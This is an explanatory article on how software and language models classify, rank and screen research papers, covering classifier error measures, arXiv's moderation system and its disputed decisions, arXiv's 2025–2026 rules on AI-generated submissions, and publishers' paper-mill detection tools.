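# Machine classification of research literature and its influence on what science gets noticed

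## How machines sort research papers and how their errors are measured

Machine classification of research literature uses software to decide where a paper belongs and how easily readers can find it. Programs check submissions to journals and preprint servers (sites where researchers post papers before peer review), attach subject labels, order search results, pick out studies for reviews of medical evidence, and suggest references to writers. Publishers and libraries adopted these programs largely because of the volume of papers. Checco, Bracciale and colleagues (2021), in *AI-assisted peer review*, cite a figure of 6.1% annual growth since 2013 in manuscripts sent to peer-reviewed journals. When Reyes-Galindo (2016) described the preprint server arXiv in *Automating the Horae*, it handled 100,000 submissions a year with fewer than six full-time employees.

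Most of these programs are classifiers, which assign a document to one or more categories, usually after learning from labelled examples. Like people, they make mistakes, and how much harm a mistake does depends on the stage the paper has reached.

### Five decisions about one paper

An imaginary paper by a team in Peru reports a randomised trial of a reading app for people with low vision. A randomised trial is an experiment that assigns patients to treatments by chance.

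A journal's publisher first screens submissions with software that looks for plagiarism and faulty formatting. An editor who sees a bad result may reject the paper without sending it to reviewers. A physics team might submit to arXiv first, where a software filter and volunteer moderators decide whether to accept the paper and which category to put it in. A wrong rejection delays the team by months, and if they give up, the study goes unread.

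Once a paper is published, libraries and catalogues assign it a subject. The US National Library of Medicine uses an algorithm to index the biomedical database MEDLINE, and *Algorithmic indexing in MEDLINE frequently overlooks important concepts* found that 9.6% of the records it examined had broad headings where more precise ones existed. A librarian who searches for "Visually Impaired Persons" will miss a trial that the algorithm filed only under "Vision Disorders". OpenAlex, an open catalogue covering all fields, gives a paper one main topic from a list of 4,516, and its help page, *Topics*, describes the method. A wrong topic can distort the paper's measured impact, because OpenAlex compares the paper's citations with the average for its subfield.

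Search engines such as Google Scholar and PubMed then rank the paper in their results, and a low position means it gets less attention. *Biases in Scholarly Recommender Systems* (Färber, Coutinho and Yuan, 2023) describes an eye-tracking study of Google's results in which people looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked far more on the first.

The paper may next be considered for a systematic review, a summary that aims to cover every study on a medical question. Cochrane, the largest producer of such reviews, uses a classifier to discard records that do not report randomised trials. If the classifier discards this paper, its result may never reach the pooled evidence that policymakers and drug regulators consult, unless a reviewer happens to find the paper in a reference list.

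Whoever writes the next paper on the subject makes the last decision, which is whether to cite the trial, with help from a recommendation tool or a language model (an AI system that can read, classify and write text after training on large amounts of it). If the paper omits the trial, the trial gets one fewer citation and may also become less visible, since search engines often give weight to citations.

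### How a classifier learns

The oldest method still in use counts words. Ginsparg, Houle and colleagues used it in 2003, in *Mapping Subsets of Scholarly Information*, to find the biology scattered through arXiv's physics categories. Volunteers went through 5,565 recent articles and marked 466 whose main subject was biological. Each of their decisions is a training label, the answer the program should learn to reproduce. The program turned every title and abstract into a list of numbers, one for each word in the vocabulary, and ignored word order. A word's number is its count in the document multiplied by log(n/DF), where n is the number of documents and DF is the number that contain the word. A word that occurs in every document therefore gets a zero, since log 1 = 0, while each occurrence of a rare word adds a lot.

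Learning means finding a weight for each word. The document's score is

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

where the x's are the document's numbers, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. The team used a support vector machine, a method that looks for weights that put the biology papers above zero and the others below it, with as wide a gap as possible and some allowance for exceptions. "Protein" ended up at +8.57, "dna" at +7.08 and "quantum" at −1.43. Applied to 28,830 articles going back to 1992, the classifier picked out 1,649, and arXiv opened a quantitative biology category that September. Some words misled it. "Genetic" often came from "genetic algorithms", a programming technique, and "epidemic" from papers on how rumours spread, so the team added common two-word phrases to the vocabulary.

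Word counts miss the similarity between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" because the two phrases share no words. An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, arranged so that similar texts lie close together, and a classifier can learn weights for these numbers much as it does for word counts. How much embeddings help depends on how fine the distinction is. *Density, asymmetry and citation dynamics in scientific literature* (2025) reports that a simple classifier identified a paper's field correctly 98% of the time using word counts and between 94% and 100% of the time using four kinds of neural embedding, so whole fields are easy to separate either way. Recognising a randomised trial from its abstract is harder. For this task, Qin, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning for identifying randomised controlled trials when conducting systematic reviews*, combined four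 versions of BERT, a language model that represents each word according to the words around it. The share of selected papers that were real trials was about twice as high with their system as with an older word-count classifier, and both missed equally few trials.

Newer language models can classify papers without a training stage. The operator writes a prompt that contains the abstract and the list of categories and asks for the best match. The prompt may include a few worked examples, or the operator may split the choice into a chain of smaller questions, such as the broad field first and then the speciality. *Automating Categorization of Scientific Texts with In-Context Learning and Prompt-Chaining* (2026) explores both techniques for subject tagging. Prompting a large model for every item in a big catalogue is expensive. The alternative is fine-tuning, which continues the training of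 a smaller model on labelled examples. OpenAlex switched to a fine-tuned classifier in October 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 assigned topics to 2 million works, and these labels were used to train Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model that now labels the catalogue.

### Threshold, precision, recall and base rate

Whatever the method, the output is usually a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as a positive decision. Cochrane's methodologists insisted on keeping at least 99% of trials. In *Machine learning reduced workload with minimal risk of missing studies*, Thomas, McDonald and colleagues (2021) looked for the threshold that would achieve this on 49,025 records. An earlier team had checked the full text of every record, and 1,587 of them reported trials. The counts below are approximate and are based on the error rates estimated in the 2021 paper.

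| | Reports a trial | Does not report a trial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold (kept) | 1,571 | 17,552 | 19,123 |
| Below the threshold (discarded) | 16 | 29,886 | 29,902 |
| Total | 1,587 | 47,438 | 49,025 |

Recall is the share of items truly belonging to a category that the system selects. Precision is the share of selected items that truly belong to the category. The base rate is the share of all items examined that truly belong to the category.

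recall = 1,571 / 1,587 = 0.99

precision = 1,571 / 19,123 = 0.08

base rate = 1,587 / 49,025 = 0.03

Eleven of every twelve records that the classifier keeps are thus false alarms. Raising the threshold would remove many of them but would also lose trials. Qin and colleagues report this trade-off for their own system, which had a precision of 0.95 at a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.35 at a recall of 0.99. Which setting is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Their human reviewers needed about 13 seconds to screen a record, so a false alarm wastes little time and matters less than a lost trial. In fraud detection, a false alarm puts an honest author under suspicion and may well be worse than a missed case.

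Low precision need not mean a bad classifier, because precision also depends on the base rate:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

The classifier wrongly labeled 17,552 of the 47,438 non-trials as trials, a false-alarm rate of 0.37. If half the records had been trials, the same classifier with the same threshold would have had a precision of 0.73. Comparing precision figures from collections with different base rates is therefore risky.

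Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is also nearly useless for rare categories. A program that answered "not a trial" 49,025 times would be right 97% of the time and find no trials. Ginsparg and colleagues had a similar problem on arXiv. In categories with fewer than 1,000 papers, their classifier settled on thresholds that missed far too many papers, because assigning none to the category already fit the data well. They had to convert the classifier's scores into probabilities to bring recall back up. New subjects start as small categories, so this kind of error affects them first.

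Single human reviewers in the study by Qin and colleagues found 92% of the trials on average, so a recall of 99% is a demanding standard.

### Random error and bias

Average recall does not show which kinds of papers a classifier misses. Random errors are unrelated to the kind of paper, and would affect different papers on another run. Bias is error that affects some kinds of papers more than others, such as those in certain languages or fields, from certain institutions, or on new subjects.

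Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, measured both random variation and bias in six language models that reviewed papers from ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. When one model reviewed the same paper ten times, its scores on a ten-point scale had a standard deviation of about half a point for four of the models, and of 1.24 points for the least consistent, Gemini 3.5 Flash. Averaging several runs reduces this variation but doesn't remove a consistent bias. To look for bias, the team had another model rewrite 504 papers in a confident style and in a cautious style, with instructions not to change the findings. All six reviewers preferred the confident version, between 1.3 and 7 times as often as the cautious one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21% of the papers only in the confident version, and 2.8% only in the cautious version.

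Few real papers would receive the full penalty, because the cautious rewrites contained 13.6 hedges (expressions such as "appears to") per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals. Rewrites that imitated native and non-native English made little difference, with ratios between 0.9 and 1.3, none statistically significant. The non-native versions were grammatically correct, though, so the result may not extend to papers in faulty English.

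The usual test for bias in a yes-or-no classifier is to compute recall separately for each group. Thomas and colleagues tested their classifier on studies that earlier Cochrane reviews had included. It found 99.5% of those with a reasonably full title and abstract, but 94% of all studies. These figures imply a recall of roughly 76% for studies with little text, although some of those records were letters or editorials, which lowers the figure. Cochrane therefore sends records with little text to people. The classifier also missed old trials more often than recent ones. Its training records were almost all in English, so it is unclear whether it would have found the Peruvian trial if the team had published in Spanish. *Prestige over merit* (2025) warns that language models may also learn existing hierarchies of institutional prestige from their training text.

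### What past decisions teach

Training labels usually come from people who classified papers before machines did. Their mistakes often do only modest damage when a label records a fact, such as whether a study is a randomised trial. *Goals and strategies for the indexing of publication types and study designs* estimates that the National Library of Medicine's human indexers missed about 3% of randomised trials and wrongly tagged about 5% of articles as trials.

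Labels that record a judgement of merit are riskier. Checco and colleagues trained a neural network on past review outcomes for about 3,300 papers from three conferences, using only surface features such as word frequencies, readability scores, page counts and file size. For one engineering conference, it still predicted acceptance or rejection correctly 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In an early version, certain first names counted in a paper's favour.

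Suppose that reviewers used to reject sound papers from Peru more often than equally sound ones from the United States. A classifier trained on those decisions would learn to give negative weight to features the rejected papers share, perhaps a turn of phrase or references to regional journals, even if the operator had deleted every name and country. Ordinary testing would not expose the fault, because the same reviewers labelled the test papers, so a classifier that repeats their bias scores better than one that corrects it. Checco and colleagues call machine learning "inherently conservative" and expect it to lag when the quality of work from an under-represented country rises. Their results are consistent with this kind of bias, but also with a more charitable explanation they allow, in which careless presentation goes with careless research and surface features are a fair shortcut for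 judging quality.

Other sources of labels have similar weaknesses. Färber and colleagues point out that recommendation systems often learn from clicks, which partly reflect where an earlier system placed each paper. A small model trained on a larger model's labels can reproduce the larger model's errors.

### When errors add up

Suppose a relevant paper reaches its readers only if all five decisions are correct, each step has a recall of 95%, and errors at different steps are independent. The probabilities then multiply, so 0.95⁵, or 77%, of relevant papers get through. With a recall of 85% at each step, 44% do. Bias compounds in the same way. If one group of papers has 95% recall at each step and another has 85%, the gap of ten percentage points grows to 33 points by the end.

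The 77% figure assumes that the steps fail independently, which is probably false. A paper that has no abstract, or that uses the vocabulary of a new subject, is likely to cause problems for every program that works from abstracts. The share of papers that get through could range from 75%, if each of the five steps dropped a different 5% of the papers, to 95%, if they all dropped the same 5%.

Correlated errors thus reduce the total loss in a strict chain, but they make the same papers fail at several steps. The chance that all five steps fail the same paper is 0.05⁵, or about one in three million, if the errors are independent, and one in twenty if they are fully correlated. Outside a strict chain, a paper that one program misclassifies can still be found through another. A trial with the wrong MEDLINE heading can still turn up in Google Scholar, for example, but the second program helps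 little if it fails on the same papers as the first.

Research on language models in other tasks gives some idea of how correlated such errors might be. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance, and more accurate models had more errors in common. The team also simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If twenty employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, though some of those were presumably poor candidates.

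Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, dispute how much such agreement proves. When they reanalysed the same question sets and allowed for some questions being harder than others, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, and a flaw shared by similar models can't be distinguished this way from a hard question. They therefore could not settle whether shared flaws or hard questions explained the agreement. For a paper that every program misses, the outcome is the same either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the models share a flaw, a program built on a different model helps, but a paper that is hard for any program to classify needs a human reader or a fuller abstract.

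## Screening preprints at arXiv

At arXiv, a paper that is hard for the software to classify goes to a human reader. Paul Ginsparg, the physicist who founded the server in 1991 and a co-author of the 2003 biology classifier, built the screening software to save arXiv's volunteer moderators time. The moderators check, usually from the title and abstract alone, that a submission is in the right category and is scholarly work of interest to some research community, but arXiv does not offer peer review.

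### From submission to announcement

Software first checks each paper's form, looking for duplicate files, missing text or references, and author names in the wrong order. It also compares the paper with the archive and reports any shared run of seven or more words, as Ginsparg explained in *Preprint Déjà Vu* (2017). Staff look at whatever fails. When Reyes-Galindo studied the system in 2015, authors at recognised institutions faced much less scrutiny at this stage, or none, while outsiders needed established users to vouch for them.

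Next comes a subject classifier. Moderators' past decisions supply its training labels, and every day's decisions add more, according to the magazine Nautilus. The method is naive Bayes, which computes a score for each category c:

score(c) = log P(c) + Σ log P(w | c)

P(c) is the share of past papers that belong to the category. P(w | c) is the frequency of the word w in those papers, and the sum runs over the technical words in the new paper. The classifier selects the category with the highest score. If "superconductivity" makes up one word in 1,000 in condensed-matter papers and one in 100,000 in astrophysics papers, each occurrence multiplies the odds of condensed matter over astrophysics by 100.

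Sometimes the classifier found no good subject match for a paper. Ginsparg told Reyes-Galindo that when he looked at these papers, they turned out to be fringe work. This surprised him because he had designed the program to sort by subject, but it seemed to be detecting quality.

Another check counts very common words, such as "and", "or", "it" and "that", instead of words related to the paper's subject. People trained in the same field tend to use these common words in similar proportions. Ginsparg applied principal component analysis to these counts, which condenses many word frequencies into a few numbers that keep most of the variation between papers. Plotted on two axes, physics papers form one group and computer science papers another, and a few papers lie far from both.

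The software holds such outliers for a person to review rather than rejecting them. The one exception Nautilus mentions is a rejected paper that its author resubmits under another name. A moderator can publish a held paper in the category the author chose, move it to another specialist category or to general physics or general mathematics, or reject it. arXiv tells moderators to accept a paper when in doubt.

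Under "negative moderation", arXiv automatically publishes any paper that nobody flags, whether or not a moderator has looked at it. In 2016 a paper that arrived just before the 4 p.m. deadline went online at 8 p.m., so moderators sometimes had only four hours to object. A busy moderator's inattention therefore helps most authors, but it delays flagged papers, which wait until somebody acts.

Moderators see the classifier's scores when they decide, and their decisions are then used to train it, which creates a feedback loop. If moderators rely on the scores, the classifier's mistakes will enter its training data as correct answers. The moderators Reyes-Galindo interviewed doubted that the scores strongly shaped their decisions. He did not test this, but he cites experiments in which decision aids biased their users.

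### The general physics category

For his study, Reyes-Galindo interviewed Ginsparg and, over two weeks in 2015, five physics moderators chosen for geographical convenience. He also interviewed or wrote to people who had run into problems with the filter, including two junior scientists who had struggled to post papers and the founder of viXra, a rival server that accepts almost anything. Two senior journal editors commented on his analysis. Interviews on this scale can explain how the screening works and how authors experience it, but they can't measure how often it goes wrong.

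He took his frequencies from a separate analysis of every moderation decision on physics papers from July 2014 to June 2015. Moderators rejected just under 1% of the papers. One moderator he interviewed remembered rejecting three to five papers in ten years but moving papers between categories fairly often. Nautilus reported that 302 papers ended up in general physics during the twelve months of the analysis, out of more than 100,000 on the whole server.

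Ginsparg created the general physics category for authors who had the credentials to post but whose papers interested none of the specialist communities. arXiv's website presented it like any other category, but physicists on blogs and forums called it a trash bin and a home for crackpots. Ginsparg himself thought that having a paper moved there was "not a devastating black mark" but looked odd.

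One physicist, whom Reyes-Galindo calls Sisyphus, had worked for about 35 years with mathematical techniques that most of his colleagues avoided. He had held temporary positions at around a dozen highly ranked universities and had posted papers in theoretical high-energy physics without trouble. By his account, arXiv then refused one because he had been writing papers of this sort for decades and the referee saw no reason to keep posting them. arXiv offered to post the paper if a mainstream journal published it, and he gave up. When it later appeared in a conference volume, arXiv accepted it but put it in general physics, which he took as an attempt to reduce its impact. None of the moderators or editors in the study could imagine a journal rejecting a paper because of its arXiv category, although some younger interviewees feared this.

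The more certain harm is lost attention. Many researchers learn about new papers from the lists that arXiv issues for each category, and an astrophysicist who reads only the astrophysics list will not see a paper in general physics unless they search for it. According to arXiv's help page *Appealing a moderation decision*, arXiv does not announce a paper in its new category if the paper was already public when it moved. An author who wins an appeal after the paper is public therefore gets the right category but misses its list. Even a paper's position on the list is associated with later citations. Reyes-Galindo did not compare readership, so it is unknown how many readers a paper loses in general physics.

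Classification affected attention long before arXiv existed. Roth (2026), a historian and sociologist, describes an index of physics preprints that the German laboratory DESY published from 1963. Physicists there gave mainstream papers more keywords, which made those papers easier to find. In 2020 arXiv introduced a machine-learning tool that suggests categories to authors and presented it as a way to give them more say. Roth objects that its suggestions still follow boundaries that earlier librarians and moderators drew for practical reasons.

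### Two disputed decisions

In December 2015 Nicolas Gisin, a prominent quantum physicist in Geneva, publicly complained about arXiv's treatment of two doctoral students. According to Gisin (2015) in *Thought police*, the students worked on quantum optics and, in their free time, wrote a paper concluding that a black hole evaporates before anything can fall into it. They submitted it to the general relativity category in 2014, and arXiv held it for months before rejecting it without saying which rule it broke. Gisin believed the paper was wrong, but neither he nor the colleagues he asked could find the mistake, and the peer-reviewed journal *Physics Letters A* published it. When arXiv immediately rejected the students' second paper, which only simplified the proof of an accepted result, Gisin concluded that they were on a blacklist. Physics Today (2016) reported that other scientists then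 called for more openness about the screening.

Ginsparg told Nautilus that arXiv had no blacklist, but that the software may flag people whose earlier submissions moderators have rejected, which could look much like a blacklist to the students. A reader of Gisin's post replied that arXiv had accepted a very similar result at about the same time. If so, the conclusion alone probably did not prompt the moderators' objection. The students never appealed.

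Ginsparg had no part in the decision, but he looked at the papers afterwards and thought they contained elementary errors. In *Preprint Déjà Vu* he cited the case as an example of moderators sparing students embarrassment. This defence is hard to reconcile with the idea of a light filter. Stuart Shieber, who has moderated arXiv's computation and language papers since the 1990s, writes in *Moderating principles* (2022) that a result need not be novel, interesting or even correct, because judging that is the job of peer review.

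The astrophysicist Phillip Helbig appealed after arXiv moved his paper about the age of the universe from astrophysics to general physics in 2020. *Monthly Notices of the Royal Astronomical Society*, one of the oldest journals in the field, published the same paper. According to Baez and Helbig (2022), arXiv took more than three months to give Helbig a reason, which was that the paper lacked substance. The cosmologist Max Tegmark, who intervened for him, was instead told about legal constraints. The appeal failed after more than four months. arXiv also refused to list the paper under astrophysics in addition to general physics, and the paper is not on the server. The chair of arXiv's scientific advisory committee told Helbig that machine learning had played no part in the decision.

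John Baez, the mathematical physicist who published Helbig's account, thinks the paper clearly belonged in astrophysics. He also understands why arXiv keeps appeals short and says little about its reasons, since he has dealt with people who argue endlessly for their crackpot papers.

Ginsparg's broader defence is that moderators apply only a minimal standard, that the software only flags submissions for them to look at again, and that authors can appeal. He cites a 2016 survey of nearly 40,000 users, in which 99% were satisfied overall. Users also agreed that arXiv should continue its quality control, though he gives no percentage. The survey is good evidence that the filter serves readers but weak evidence about wrongful rejections, because arXiv turned away few people, and they may have stopped using it.

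### Unorthodox work and incompetent work

A filter that measures distance from normal scientific language cannot, by itself, distinguish unorthodox work from incompetent work. An amateur who never learned a field's vocabulary is an outlier, and a trained physicist who borrows methods from elsewhere may be one too. Reyes-Galindo took a paper that arXiv had moved to general physics and showed it to a scientist who knew its unusual technique. The scientist did not think the author was a crank, but he said one of the diagrams was the sort of thing that makes physicists think someone is.

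Whether a flagged paper is accepted therefore depends a lot on the moderator's patience. Shieber typically rejects papers that combine language with some remote subject, such as his example of a theory of meaning based on quantum gravity, because he has no time to work out whether they make sense. He admits in *Moderating principles* that he may be turning away a breakthrough, but he expects its author to be able to explain it to a specialist. The author can also still try a journal.

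Some physicists think arXiv's screening does keep out good work. Lee Smolin told Nautilus that he knew of three good papers by professionals in his field that arXiv had excluded or challenged. The historian David Kaiser pointed out that ideas now central to quantum information science came partly from the counterculture of the 1970s, and doubted that some of the more colourful ones would have got onto arXiv.

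The low rejection rate does not refute these concerns, because good unorthodox papers are presumably rare. If they made up 1% of submissions and arXiv rejected half of them, that would add only half a percentage point to the overall rate.

arXiv could find out more from its own records. Specialists who did not know the outcome could judge a sample of papers for competence and for unorthodoxy. If the software flagged competent unorthodox papers more often than competent conventional ones, or if moderators rejected them more often, the filter would be biased. Later publication in a journal would be a cheaper measure of competence than specialists' judgements, but referees may share the moderators' tastes. To separate the software's influence from the moderators' own preferences, arXiv would have to hide the scores from moderators for a random sample of papers and compare the decisions. Rewriting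 flagged papers in conventional prose and running them through the filter again would show how many flags came from style alone.

Given how the software works, it probably flags some unorthodox papers for their language. Without such data, it is unknown whether many of those papers then fail screening.

### When good prose became cheap

All this screening relied on it being hard for non-scientists to write like scientists. In an interview with Singh (2025), Ginsparg described arXiv's filter as "career review". An experienced moderator could usually tell at a glance whether an author knew a field's literature and methods. Language models have made that much harder. When Ginsparg's son asked one how to publicise a new theory of the universe, it produced a professional-looking paper with figures and references in less than five minutes, along with instructions for submitting it to arXiv. The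 abstract and even single paragraphs of such papers can seem reasonable, and the gaps show only when someone tries to follow the argument. Ginsparg suspects that polished prose, once a sign of competence, could even become a reason to doubt a paper.

Because language models can imitate normal scientific prose, the check on word use may now pass an empty paper while holding one by a sincere outsider with an awkward style. Ginsparg has been building prototype detectors that still look at common words but also at text density, bullet-point structures typical of language models, and traces of machine translation. He wants them only to flag papers for closer reading, because many authors use language models for harmless purposes such as correcting their English.

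Rejections have risen sharply since 2023. The number of papers that arXiv holds for review has grown even faster, CERN Courier (2026) reported in July. Ginsparg attributes the surge in submissions mainly to new submitters.

### New rules in 2025 and 2026

arXiv responded with a series of rules, which Gault (2026) traces. They differ in how much they leave to anyone's judgement.

| Date | Rule | Who or what decides |
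|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Computer science reviews and position papers need proof of acceptance by a peer-reviewed journal or conference | Moderators decide what counts as a review; outside referees judge its quality |
| January 2026 | New authors need an endorsement from an existing arXiv author; an academic email address is no longer enough | The endorser |
| May 2026 | Authors who submit unchecked AI output face a one-year suspension | Software and readers point out suspects; arXiv judges the evidence |
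| October 2026 | Each submitter may send two papers per calendar month and have three active at a time | A count, whatever the papers contain |

arXiv justified the October 2025 rule by saying that many reviews had become little more than annotated bibliographies, which language models produce easily. Such papers had never been an official content type, and moderators had let them in at their own discretion, as The Decoder reported. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written*, checked the reasoning. They had a language model separate reviews and position papers from other papers by title and abstract, and then used detection software to estimate how many in each group were machine-written. In computer science the estimates were 21.4% for reviews and position papers and 14.0% for the rest, so arXiv was right that the problem was more common among reviews. But other papers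 are far more numerous, and they accounted for almost six times as many of the machine-written ones.

The rule also affects some subjects much more than others. Reviews and position papers made up 49% of the Computers and Society category and 2.4% of computer vision. These shares are upper limits on what arXiv would lose, since papers that have passed peer review still qualify. The detection software's errors also affect the estimates, which do not show which kind of paper takes more of a moderator's time.

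Suspension requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", according to arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson. He gave CERN Courier examples such as references to papers that do not exist, or a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible. After the one-year suspension, it may require some of them to submit only peer-reviewed work, typically for three papers. Research-integrity experts welcomed the rule but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026). Because the standard of proof is so high, the rule mostly catches carelessness, and someone who fabricates a paper and then checks its references would probably escape.

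The monthly limit is a response to rising submissions. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), the post that announced the limit, reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Moderators used to restrict only people who submitted far more than anyone could plausibly write, but AI tools have made it unclear how much that is. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blamed a relatively small group of authors whose many poor papers delay everyone else's by days or weeks.

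A numerical limit ignores content, so it cannot penalise an unusual style or idea, but it also restricts authors who have done nothing wrong. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the policy, gives the example of a laboratory with three papers ready after two years of work. Rejected papers count towards the limit, so a moderator's mistake now also uses up half of the author's monthly allowance. The limit applies only to the person who submits the paper, and the astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns to submit. Avasthi notes that a paper mill, a business that produces and sells fabricated or low-quality manuscripts, could do the same. She would rather arXiv used more software, for example to check whether a paper's statistics can be recomputed from its data.

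In October, the first month under the limit, arXiv received 42,152 submissions, another record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4% more than in September and close to the average monthly growth over the previous year, so the limit had no visible effect on the total. But one month is limited evidence, and the total could keep rising even if the limit stops the heaviest submitters, as long as enough new authors arrive.

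## Screening manuscripts for fraud and machine-written text

A cap on submissions like arXiv's would do little to protect journals, because a paper mill can spread its manuscripts across many journals and authors' names. Mills seem to work from templates, reusing sentences and changing the technical terms, and they may send one manuscript to several journals until one accepts it. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 3% of papers in biology and medicine come from mills. After buying the publisher Hindawi, Wiley retracted nearly 11,000 suspected mill papers in two years and shut 19 journals. Publishers now use software to try to catch such papers before editors and reviewers spend time on them.

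### Signals of a suspect manuscript

Publishers and arXiv check manuscripts for plagiarism, but authors can disguise copied passages with paraphrasing software. This software tends to replace technical terms with strange synonyms, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence". Guillaume Cabanac, Cyril Labbé and Alexander Magazinov keep a public catalogue of these "tortured phrases". Springer Nature, one of the largest publishers, has built a detector based on it, as its research integrity director explains in *Harnessing technology to strengthen research integrity* (Graf, 2025).

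Another Springer Nature tool checks whether each reference is relevant to the passage that cites it. Paper mills often cite their own earlier papers, possibly for clients who pay for citations. The company's SnappShot program looks for duplicated or altered images of gels and blots, which biologists use to show which proteins or pieces of DNA a sample contains. Springer Nature's nonsense-text detector, formerly called Geppetto, divides a paper into sections and scores each for the probability that AI generated it, according to Digital Scholarship's *Springer Nature Unveils Two New AI Tools to Protect Research Integrity*.

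Some screening examines the people involved in a submission. STM's *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026), a report commissioned by a publishers' association and based on interviews with 18 integrity and publishing experts, describes checks on email addresses and on ORCID identifiers, which distinguish researchers with the same name. One publisher's auditors search for networks of problematic submissions across its journals. Publishers also monitor peer review, since paper mills may bribe editors or manipulate the process.

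Data invented from scratch can escape all these checks. Van Rossum (2024), who directs the publishers' shared screening platform, acknowledges in *The Research Integrity Hub* that current tools mostly detect copying or manipulation of existing material.

### Shared tools and who acts on a flag

A publisher working alone can't know that a competitor has the same manuscript under review. STM, the association behind the interviews, launched its Integrity Hub in 2022 partly to solve this problem. One of its first two tools let staff upload a suspicious manuscript for a set of checks. The other automatically compared each new submission with manuscripts under review elsewhere. By May 2024 it was checking 20,000 manuscripts a month and finding that more than 1% were duplicates. The Hub also connects publishers to outside products, and Elsevier and Springer Nature have contributed their own tools.

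STM (2026) reports that the Hub now uses 20 tools to screen 200,000 papers a month for more than 50 publishers, and intercepts about 1,000 of them on suspicion of paper-mill activity. An earlier STM page gave the same number of interceptions for 125,000 papers, so the reported share has fallen from about 0.8% to 0.5%. Mills may have learned to avoid detection, publishers that joined more recently may attract fewer mills, or the figure of 1,000 may be out of date. Neither count distinguishes papers that came from mills from honest papers intercepted by mistake.

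Each publisher decides what to do with the Hub's results. The publishers STM interviewed insisted that people assess the flags, and some large publishers have integrity teams of more than 100. One publisher screens manuscripts at submission, after revision and again just before acceptance, because some problems appear only later. Another suddenly received a large number of poor papers based on public datasets, so it wrote new validation requirements and began rejecting papers before peer review if they didn't meet the requirements.

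Springer Nature used nearly 60 AI tools on more than 1.5 million papers in 2025, according to *Springer Nature expands AI tools across publishing workflow to boost author satisfaction* in Knowledgespeak, a trade news service. When the reference checker finds several irrelevant references, integrity staff examine the manuscript and decide whether to withdraw it, according to the company's *New research integrity AI tool added to Springer Nature's growing portfolio* (2025). But if a manuscript contains many tortured phrases, the company withdraws it. Graf mentions no manual check at that step, although he writes that the tools in general support human judgement rather than replace it. Without clearer rules, different journals can handle similar flags differently, according to a Knowledgespeak commentary.

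### Base rates and false flags

Human checks matter because precision falls when the base rate is low, as it did for Cochrane's trial classifier. Suppose a tool has 90% recall and wrongly flags 5% of honest papers. The table shows the results for 10,000 manuscripts at two base rates.

| | 2% fraudulent | 10% fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent manuscripts | 200 | 1,000 |
| Fraudulent and flagged | 180 | 900 |
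| Honest manuscripts | 9,800 | 9,000 |
| Honest but flagged | 490 | 450 |
| All flags | 670 | 1,350 |
| Precision | 27% | 67% |

At the lower base rate, nearly three in four flagged manuscripts come from honest authors. The same tool harms about as many honest authors in both columns. The share of mill papers varies more between journals than the table suggests. Scancar and colleagues cite reports that range from 2% to 46% of submissions. At 46%, 94% of the tool's flags would be correct. An editor who has learned to trust the tool at a journal that mills have targeted could do a lot of damage by applying the same rule at a journal that mills have ignored.

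Cutting false alarms improves precision more than raising recall does. If 2% of papers are fraudulent, lowering the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise the tool's precision to 65%, and it would wrongly flag 98 of every 10,000 papers screened. Catching every fraudulent paper with the false-alarm rate still at 5% would raise precision to only 29%.

Using several tools can help or hurt, depending on how a publisher combines their results. If it ran 20 independent tools, each with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and investigated every paper flagged by any of them, it would investigate 18% of honest papers. If it instead required two independent tools like the one in the table to agree, it would catch 162 of the 200 frauds and wrongly flag about 25 honest papers, for a precision of 87%. Real tools are unlikely to be independent, though, because one awkward paragraph might trigger both a phrase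 checker and a detector of machine-written text.

### A scan of 2.6 million cancer papers

The largest public test of paper-mill detection, by Scancar and colleagues, appeared in the medical journal *BMJ*. They trained a BERT model on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted cancer papers that Retraction Watch, a database of retractions, had tagged as paper-mill products. The model scores each sentence separately and averages the results.

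The team also needed 2,202 genuine papers for comparison. These were harder to collect because nobody can certify thousands of papers as genuine, so the team chose groups that it thought contained few mill papers. A third came from Sweden, Norway and Finland, and another third from four prestigious journals, including *Cell*. To keep the program from just learning to recognise Chinese authors' English, the team added 600 highly cited papers from Taiwan and 101 papers from Chinese institutions in the same four journals.

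On 551 papers held back from training, the program caught 87% of the mill papers and wrongly flagged 4% of the controls. The team then tried it on 3,094 suspected mill papers that image experts had identified and 3,100 new controls. It again caught 87% of the mill papers and wrongly flagged 1% of the controls. It also flagged 72% of 873 papers that earlier studies had found to contain errors such as misidentified cell lines, although the abstracts did not show these errors.

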